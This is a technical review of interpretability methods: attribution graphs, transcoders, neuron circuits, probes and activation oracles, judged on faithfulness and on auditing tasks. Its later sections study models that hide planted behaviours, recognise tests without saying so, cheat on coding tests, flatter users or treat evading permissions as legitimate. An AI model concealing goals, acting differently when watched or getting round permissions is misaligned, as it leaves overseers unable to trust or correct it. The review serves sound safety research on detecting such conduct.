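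To explain why a head attends to a token, ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It removes them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. After each removal, it recalculates softmax over all the tokens to account for their competition for attention. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent the signals, working back through the model.

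Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to a standard test in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". They found no single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair. In Pythia-160M, the groups were smaller and depended on the wording, such as whether the sentence started with "While" or "Then".

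The two groups in GPT-2 share many components. One head in a late layer helps produce the name in both groups but receives different signals in each. Four earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair when it comes second. That cue doesn't help when the name comes first, and the late head uses more general signals about sentence structure. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would hide this difference.

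ACC++ circuits are also fairly small, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges for Gemma-2 2B on this task, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. However, only 31% of Gemma's signals met the paper's criterion for being interpretable, compared with 63% for GPT-2. That criterion is lenient, requiring only that a language model accept a signal's description more often for texts where the signal is strong than for random texts.

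ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it. This is its main gap, and it is roughly the reverse of the gap in the original attribution graphs.

### What transcoders miss

Transcoders trace computation through MLPs imperfectly. Even the largest one for the 18-layer model preserved the most likely next token on only 50% of the test prompts, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest Haiku transcoder, which produced the best-known graphs, was less accurate, with an error of 21.7%.

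Because error nodes have no inputs, any path that researchers follow back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the scores as follows:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
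- Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the tokens through features alone.

Suppose an output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node. The feature gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error node. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.9, its influence on the output, so

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.81

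replacement = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Replacement is lower because an error at any step breaks the whole path, while completeness gives credit for the steps that features do explain.

Two graphs for the same prompt can have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37. A likely reason is that its paths are longer. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step path but only 41% of a four-step path.

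Neither score measures how well a graph explains attention. A graph for the Aunt Sally prompt could get a perfect 1.0 on both without explaining why the model attended to "Sally". Scores for texts of different lengths may not be comparable. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations got longer, for reasons that are still unclear.

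Better reconstruction doesn't always improve the replacement score. The Neuronpedia review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that adding skip connections to transcoders on GPT-2 reduced reconstruction error but generally didn't raise replacement scores. The skip connections may pass on errors from earlier layers.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee that a replacement model will make the same predictions as the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active MLP neurons at each token and trained a linear correction for their combined output. The resulting models matched the original's next-token probabilities better than models with transcoders did, even though their reconstruction errors were much larger. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

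### The cost of a readable graph

Pruning makes graphs less complete, because the scores treat every removed node as an error. The table shows the effect on the graph for the International Advanced Security Group acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default threshold) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 costs little, but the last cut, which removes only 28 nodes, lowers completeness by 0.12.

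One way to limit the loss is to train transcoders with more active features than the final graph needs, then simplify the graph further by pruning. Based on their tests, Lindsey and colleagues recommend about five to ten times as many.

The simplified diagrams in published studies leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues didn't score theirs, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Neuronpedia does score diagrams that users build by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* explains that only the features the user has grouped count towards these scores.

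### When error nodes hide the path

Average scores can hide complete failures on particular prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a user who asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, writing most of the request with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refuses, and features related to refusal are active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

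This is probably because the transcoder saw little text like this in training. It is a serious limitation for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text on purpose. The problem also occurs with other text. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases, error nodes are so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

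### Features that stay inactive

A graph can also leave something out even when the transcoder works well. By default, the graph includes only active features, but a model's answer may depend on a feature that other features have switched off. For example, Haiku's "can't answer" features have to be suppressed before the model will name Michael Jordan's sport.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 3 from features that represent a conversation with a user, and −4 from features that represent a familiar name. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and has no node in the graph. The model answers because of the −4, but the graph has no edge for it. Researchers who already suspect that the feature matters can add it to the graph and trace its inputs in the usual way.

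It is hard to know which of tens of millions of features to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the right ones by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. They then focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair, and examined what suppressed them in the other. In the example, an unfamiliar name would remove the −4, leaving an input of 3 and making the feature active.

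This works only if someone can think of a suitable second prompt, which requires a rough idea of what the model might have done differently. Researchers therefore lose some of the main advantage of attribution graphs, which is being able to explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead switch off active features one at a time and look for inactive features that become active as a result.

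## Do attribution graphs show the model's own mechanism?

An attribution graph could have no error nodes and still be wrong about the model. It describes transcoders that imitate the model's MLPs, and a transcoder can produce the same outputs as an MLP in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which sort the same list by different steps. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the steps the model takes.

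Olah shows how a transcoder can go wrong even on a very simple network. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on this network normally finds the same neurons. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that responds to this input as a whole and produces all of its outputs. This uses one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The outputs are still right, but a graph for this input would show the first output depending on the second and third input numbers, which have no effect on it in the network.

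A high rate of matching outputs is therefore limited evidence that the replacement uses the original model's mechanism. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why a certain circuit is missing at that size. This conclusion is too strong, because the replacement could produce the same tokens through a different mechanism. Šekrst and Geld point out that matching outputs is a behavioural test, which can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

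Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how much it can differ from the model's own mechanism, because it has to reproduce the output of each MLP separately. By analogy, two sorting programs that agree after every step are probably the same program. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a much later one.

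### Disturbing the model and its replacement

Intervening on the model is a better test than matching its outputs. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graphs assigned to each pair of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

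The agreement is fairly good, but some of it is automatic, because constrained patching guarantees that direct effects within the patched layers match the graph. The comparison also ignored the signs of the effects, so one feature could have suppressed another that the graph shows it promoting, without lowering the correlation.

In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLPs' outputs better. One suspected cause is that the local replacement keeps the rescaling of the stream constant, whereas the real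 model adjusts it after a change.

The results suggest that attribution graphs are more reliable for connections between neighbouring layers than for long paths. The interventions in the published case studies look more successful, but they mostly changed whole groups of features and tested only whether the effects went in the expected direction.

### Two steps that look like one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, avoided the problem of not knowing the true mechanism by setting a network's weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

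e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. When each layer had its own transcoder, the second layer's transcoder read the four intermediate results, just as the network does. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, its second-layer features were never active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other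 four detected that one of the XORs was false.

A graph based on this transcoder would run from the inputs to the answer in a single step. That is wrong, because cutting the connection between the network's two layers stops it from computing the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into a single vector. Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length only √2, or about 1.41. If the other factors in the penalty equal 1, the penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76, for a feature that writes to one layer and tanh(1.41), or 0.89, for a feature that writes to two. Letting an active feature write to a second layer therefore adds 0.13 to the total penalty, while activating a separate feature there adds 0.76. The shortcut has a lower total penalty unless it needs many more features in the early layer.

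The toy network has only 16 inputs. A lookup table for a real language model might need far too many entries, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impractical. They therefore looked for signs of shortcuts in two real models.

In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders, trained jointly on the same model, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B that used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive contributions to the most likely token came from the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the contributions built up steadily over all the layers. Shortcuts would produce this concentration in the early layers, but so would a cross-layer transcoder working as intended, by replacing a chain of repeated features with one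 early feature.

A single prompt gives more specific evidence. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT License, a standard software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the graph with separate transcoders, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts, so they aren't specific to the licence. Suppressing them changed the model's continuation from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

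The cross-layer graph has no equivalent of the verb features and suggests that the model just recalls the text. The interventions are good evidence that the graph omits something the model uses, but weaker evidence that the sparsity penalty caused the omission, since a transcoder can miss a feature for other reasons.

### Does a skipped step matter?

One critic of the study argued that skipping a step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that a faithful copy should keep working on new inputs, but an unfaithful one can too. For example, two programs might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught at school. The critic maintained that only wrong predictions matter.

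The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a graph can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. The one-step graph wrongly implies that the toy network doesn't need the connection between its layers. Someone who only wants to predict outputs might never notice this error, but it would mislead someone who wants to check whether a model calculates an intermediate result, or to change that result.

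### Shorter graphs or more of the steps?

Cross-layer transcoders remain popular because their graphs have shorter paths, which are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a missing feature. In one comparison, paths averaged 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. But the extra steps in the longer graphs are sometimes more than repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this process, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the graph is unfaithful if the process also takes place in the model.

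Separate transcoders aren't a reliable standard either. Olah's transcoder covered a single layer and still memorised an input. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoders matched the direction of the real model's response about as well as cross-layer ones. Their error was lower one layer after a change, but the largest ones then accumulated errors slightly faster. The Neuronpedia review by Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally explained more of the computation for a given number of active features, though not dramatically more.

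A sensible precaution is to make both graphs and use interventions to test any step that appears in only one of them. Changing the training could also help. Lange and colleagues suggest either penalising each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty no longer favours features that write to several layers, or letting features write only to the next few layers. They hadn't tested either idea. Another researcher tried a version of the first on Qwen3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

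### From a circle to a lookup table

Some mechanisms depend on how a whole set of activations is arranged, and a list of separate features can obscure that arrangement. The main example is the helix along which language models seem to represent numbers. The helix combines a line, which tracks a number's size, with circles, which track remainders. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which is where numbers ending in 5 sit. Adding angles in this way gives the last digit of any sum.

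The attribution graphs for addition look quite different from a single rule for all numbers. They contain features that resemble entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both accounts predict that 36 + 59 ends in 5. The Neuronpedia review explains that transcoder training rewards preserving information but not geometry, so many narrow features can replace one continuous shape.

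Both accounts may be partly right. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of the circular method, although some, such as a feature for answers starting with 95, don't fit a repeating pattern. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that earlier researchers had linked to addition and whose activity follows repeating patterns. Transcoders for the model contained features that closely matched these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders can therefore preserve some of the structure, but researchers can see it only by plotting a feature's activity over many sums.

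A graph for one prompt can't show the model's general algorithm. The Neuronpedia review compares such graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers, but not how it adds any x and y. Similarly, the Dallas graph doesn't show how the model stores facts about other cities. To find a general algorithm, researchers have to compare graphs for many prompts and identify what they have in common.

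### Narrow features and broad labels

Comparing graphs is harder when a transcoder splits one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each candidate feature for saying "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities might be inactive for New York and Los Angeles because they have their own features.

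Graphs for two prompts can look different even if the model handles both in the same way. It can also be unclear whether the model or the transcoder has split a rule. Graphs of models finding a rhyme for "bent" contain features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as for the exact rhyme. The Neuronpedia review leaves open whether the model really combines these rough cues. Grouping the features into a supernode simplifies the graph but doesn't answer that question.

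People's labels, by contrast, are often too broad, and a wrong label can make a graph misleading even if every edge is correct. Besides mislabelling the feature for adding a 6 and a 9, Ameisen and colleagues mixed up features that estimate a sum to different degrees of precision. Some features also have several meanings. One feature in the researchers' "Michael Jordan" group was more active on the word "synergy".

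### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid an unfaithful replacement by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They turned to learned features because neurons seemed too numerous and too mixed in meaning for circuits. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. About 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of the behaviour, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

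Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, closed this gap in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. First, they used the neurons inside each MLP, whereas earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in the MLP's output, which mix contributions from all its neurons. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used a better attribution method, RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats attention weights and other nonlinear steps as constants, much as attribution graphs do.

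Their benchmark contains phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". They selected the circuit's neurons using 300 pairs of phrases for each sentence pattern and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. To test it, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. If the preference is normally 4 logits, falls to 0 with every neuron averaged, and is 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, the score is 3.8/4, or 95%.

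About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Setting the circuit's neurons to their average values, instead of all the others, removed nearly all of the preference. This is strong evidence that these neurons control the choice of verb, because the test uses the original model. It doesn't show what each neuron does or in what order the steps happen.

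Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of the model. They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into the same kinds of groups Anthropic had found in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They chose the neurons by hand and knew the earlier result, which makes the match less surprising. The interventions are more convincing. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals, and changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

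*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests that transcoder features and neurons are more alike than they seem. Across 13 open transcoders, many features were close copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity.

The neuron copies also seem to be the most faithful part of the transcoder. The paper compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input, using the cosine similarity between their Jacobians (tables of how much each output changes with each input). In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features. When the researchers retrained a transcoder with a million features from a different random starting point, only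 about 22,000 features reappeared, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. The features that didn't reappear depend on the random starting point, which makes them poor candidates for parts of the model's mechanism.

In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which is consistent with the shortcuts in the toy network.

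These results make neurons a sensible first choice for studying late layers, especially in models that have no transcoders yet, but they don't make trained replacements unnecessary. In a search for units that detect particular two-word phrases, transcoder features were most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and neurons almost never were. For the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons with mixed meanings, while transcoder features that combine a few neurons represent "red" more cleanly. Graphs made from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Google's transcoders.

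The connections are still complex when the graph is built from neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the preference for the correct verb.

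## How do the tools compare on the same task?

No published study appears to have scored linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs on the same task. A few have compared probes with oracles, and more have compared either probes or oracles with a language model that only reads the text.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Models may behave better when they recognise a safety test, so developers search their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this isn't enough. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it brought up the subject unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

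To find out whether activations reveal that a model has recognised a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues needed to know which prompts it had recognised. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention being tested in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies to a standard multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of replies to real users' conversations. Telling the model that it wasn't being evaluated cut both figures below 1%. However, the symbol mostly tracks exam-like questions, and it was rare on harmful requests even though the original Qwen sometimes suspected that such requests were tests.

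The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They used 10 linear probes, 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle, and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output. They built all of these on the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each tool, measured just before the model starts reasoning.

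| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Agent tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These medians don't establish a ranking. Each method leads on a different set of prompts, and all three are close to chance on the last set. The reasoning problems are a poor test, because a prompt's first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The researchers also used these same results to pick the best versions, which inflates every method's scores. Among 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, the 95th percentile was 0.692, higher than the best probe's median.

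The oracle's training doesn't seem to have added much either. With its adapter switched off, the same question gave a median AUROC of 0.362. Reversing those answers would give 0.638, slightly better than the oracle's score, although someone would have to know to reverse them.

One direction was much better for changing the model's behaviour than for detecting its state. It came from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one about talking to a real user and one about talking to an AI evaluator. On real conversations, its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. But adding it to the activations raised the share of replies with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%. A direction that fails as a probe may therefore still affect the model's behaviour.

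### Asking the model about itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an oracle with several methods that question a model or read its transcripts. The paper's own method adds a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B and trains it to answer questions about what the assistant does. The observer shares the assistant's weights and sees the same conversation.

The tests cover sycophancy, wrong answers to questions with a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tasks, false claims such as "I am human", and estimates biased by irrelevant values. The table shows the average AUROC across the five.

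| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Follow-up question after honesty training | 0.864 |
| Larger model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Qwen reading its own transcript | 0.793 |
| Follow-up question without extra training | 0.776 |

The oracle did about as well as an untrained copy of Qwen given the transcript, so there is little sign that reading activations helped on average. It did best on a separate task, predicting features of a reply before the assistant wrote it, such as whether a joke would begin with a greeting. It answered 71% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. But a fifth of the oracle's training data also involved predicting replies.

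The paper attributes part of the observer's success to its access to the assistant's internal state. As evidence, it reports that two larger models trained on the observer's data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. However, GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without that training, which weakens the evidence. The two models may have learned badly from data about another model. The comparison also leaves out linear probes, and the test of cheating has only 40 cases.

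Training the observer made the assistant easier to monitor, though the reason is unclear. On the retrained assistant, the average score rose to 0.849 for the oracle and to 0.892 for a simple follow-up question.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Those tests specify the behaviour to look for, but an auditor often doesn't know what a model is hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation with 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

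The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and used only text. It had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue.

Activation-based tools helped the agent with some models and not others. The researchers planted behaviours in models using either documents that described them or conversations that demonstrated them, and trained the models not to confess using either a milder or a stronger method. On the easiest combination, documents and the milder method, five activation-based tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Oracles were among the best of the five, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models trained with the stronger method, the five tools slightly lowered the agent's average success rate.

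An oracle could still make a large difference in a particular case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an oracle and 15 with each of two text-based tools.

A tool can score low even when it finds relevant evidence, because the agent using it may not follow up. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

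The results may also reflect the models as much as the tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tests oracles among other methods, argues that the success of interpretability on model organisms depends strongly on how researchers trained those models.

AuditBench includes no linear probes, which can only test for a behaviour that someone has already named.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

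*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that models show without any special training. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

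An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two target models. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 was left to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

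The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already get both from the text. It needed evidence of whether one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link only 0.6% of the time.

### What do the tools add before a release?

These results matter for system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Karvonen and colleagues write on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that the company often uses activation-reading tools in its system cards. One finding was that a model viewed getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy. This is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the permissions, and their results suggest that activation readings are limited evidence for such a claim. Most case studies in system cards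 also lack a text-only comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tools added.

The paper cautions that the behaviour described in system cards tends to be more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may have clearer representations. It still recommends treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive until interventions support them.

Anthropic did confirm one such reading, about Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, by finding the faulty training data.

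In an outside test, Donnelly and colleagues built one of their ten probes from a pair of prompts in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card and applied it to their version of Qwen. The probe's median AUROC just before the model began reasoning was 0.555. The method may work better on Claude.

### Probes against readers of the reasoning

Probes do better against methods that read the model's text when the question is narrow and labelled examples are available. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues designed nine tasks on which reading a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) often isn't enough. They compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning, and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On six of the nine tasks, a probe or the word classifier beat GPT-5.2.

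The clearest difference was in predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Probes trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90 on maths puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, since it nearly always predicted that the reasoning was about to end.

Other tasks gave less consistent results. In one, the prompt mentioned a Stanford professor's answer, and each method had to judge whether Qwen had deferred to it. The score is essentially the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, so random guessing gives 0.25. On questions like those used for training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and a linear probe 0.66. On questions about everyday physical problems, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46, and a probe with attention pooling scored highest, at 0.67. Another task was to predict how confident Qwen would later say it was, and the probes' scores fell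 almost to zero on a new subject.

The probes beat GPT-5.2 partly because they had many labelled examples of each task, whereas GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. The word classifier, which had the same examples but no activations, also beat GPT-5.2 on average.

A later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers and an AI agent with interpretability tools. No method was best on every task. A combination of methods, chosen using data similar to the training data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks under changed conditions.

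Goodfire's *reasoning theater* compares how accurately a probe and a text reader predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. If the probe is more accurate, the model may have settled on an answer while still appearing to weigh the options in its text.

In 2025 tests on Llama-3.3-70B, probes were not clearly better than reading the transcript at detecting deception. But a later probe could tell apart two model organisms that used identical words to deny having a hidden goal.

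### Why are attribution graphs missing?

None of these studies reports a score for attribution graphs. A probe produces a number, and a judge can mark an oracle's answer right or wrong. But a graph shows how a model produced one token, and someone has to interpret it. Some questions, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, aren't about any single token. Researchers can train a classifier to detect reasoning errors from a graph's structure, but the classifier needs labelled examples, as a probe does.

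Graphs also require transcoders, and circuit-tracer's list has none for Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in AuditBench.

The experiments with edited prompts would be a more natural benchmark for attribution graphs, because they test whether part of a prompt causes a behaviour, which is the kind of relationship a graph is meant to show. Transcoders also exist for both target models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. In the randomNum example, a graph for the incorrect "9" could show whether features for "max" and "min" contributed to it. Under the rules, an agent could read the graph but not test it with interventions, because an intervention could reveal the result the agent has to predict.

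### What does each tool demand?

The table compares the practical requirements. The figures come from particular models and setups, so they are only a rough guide.

| | Linear probe | Activation oracle | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Often tens or hundreds of examples per property | None for a new question | None |
| Preparation | Very little compute once the activations are saved | 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, 90 for 70 billion | 136 GPU-hours to train cross-layer transcoders for a 1-billion-parameter model, or none if suitable ones exist |
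| Each use | Almost free if the model is already running | One run of the oracle per token of its answer | Seconds to minutes of computing, then interpretation |
| Expert time | Designing examples and setting a threshold | Choosing tokens and questions, then checking answers | Labelling and grouping features, then testing paths |
| What the user must specify | The property | A question, which can be broad | A prompt and an output |

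An oracle needs many more queries when the auditor doesn't know where to look. AuditBench queried it five times at every token of 50 prompts. If the prompts averaged 100 tokens, that would be 25,000 answers for one model. The raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so AuditBench developed several stages of filtering.

Experimenting with edited prompts can be cheaper. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 per complete investigation, including 5 to 15 experiments. When an auditor can reproduce the behaviour, editing prompts is usually a better first step than any of the three tools because it directly measures what changes the behaviour.
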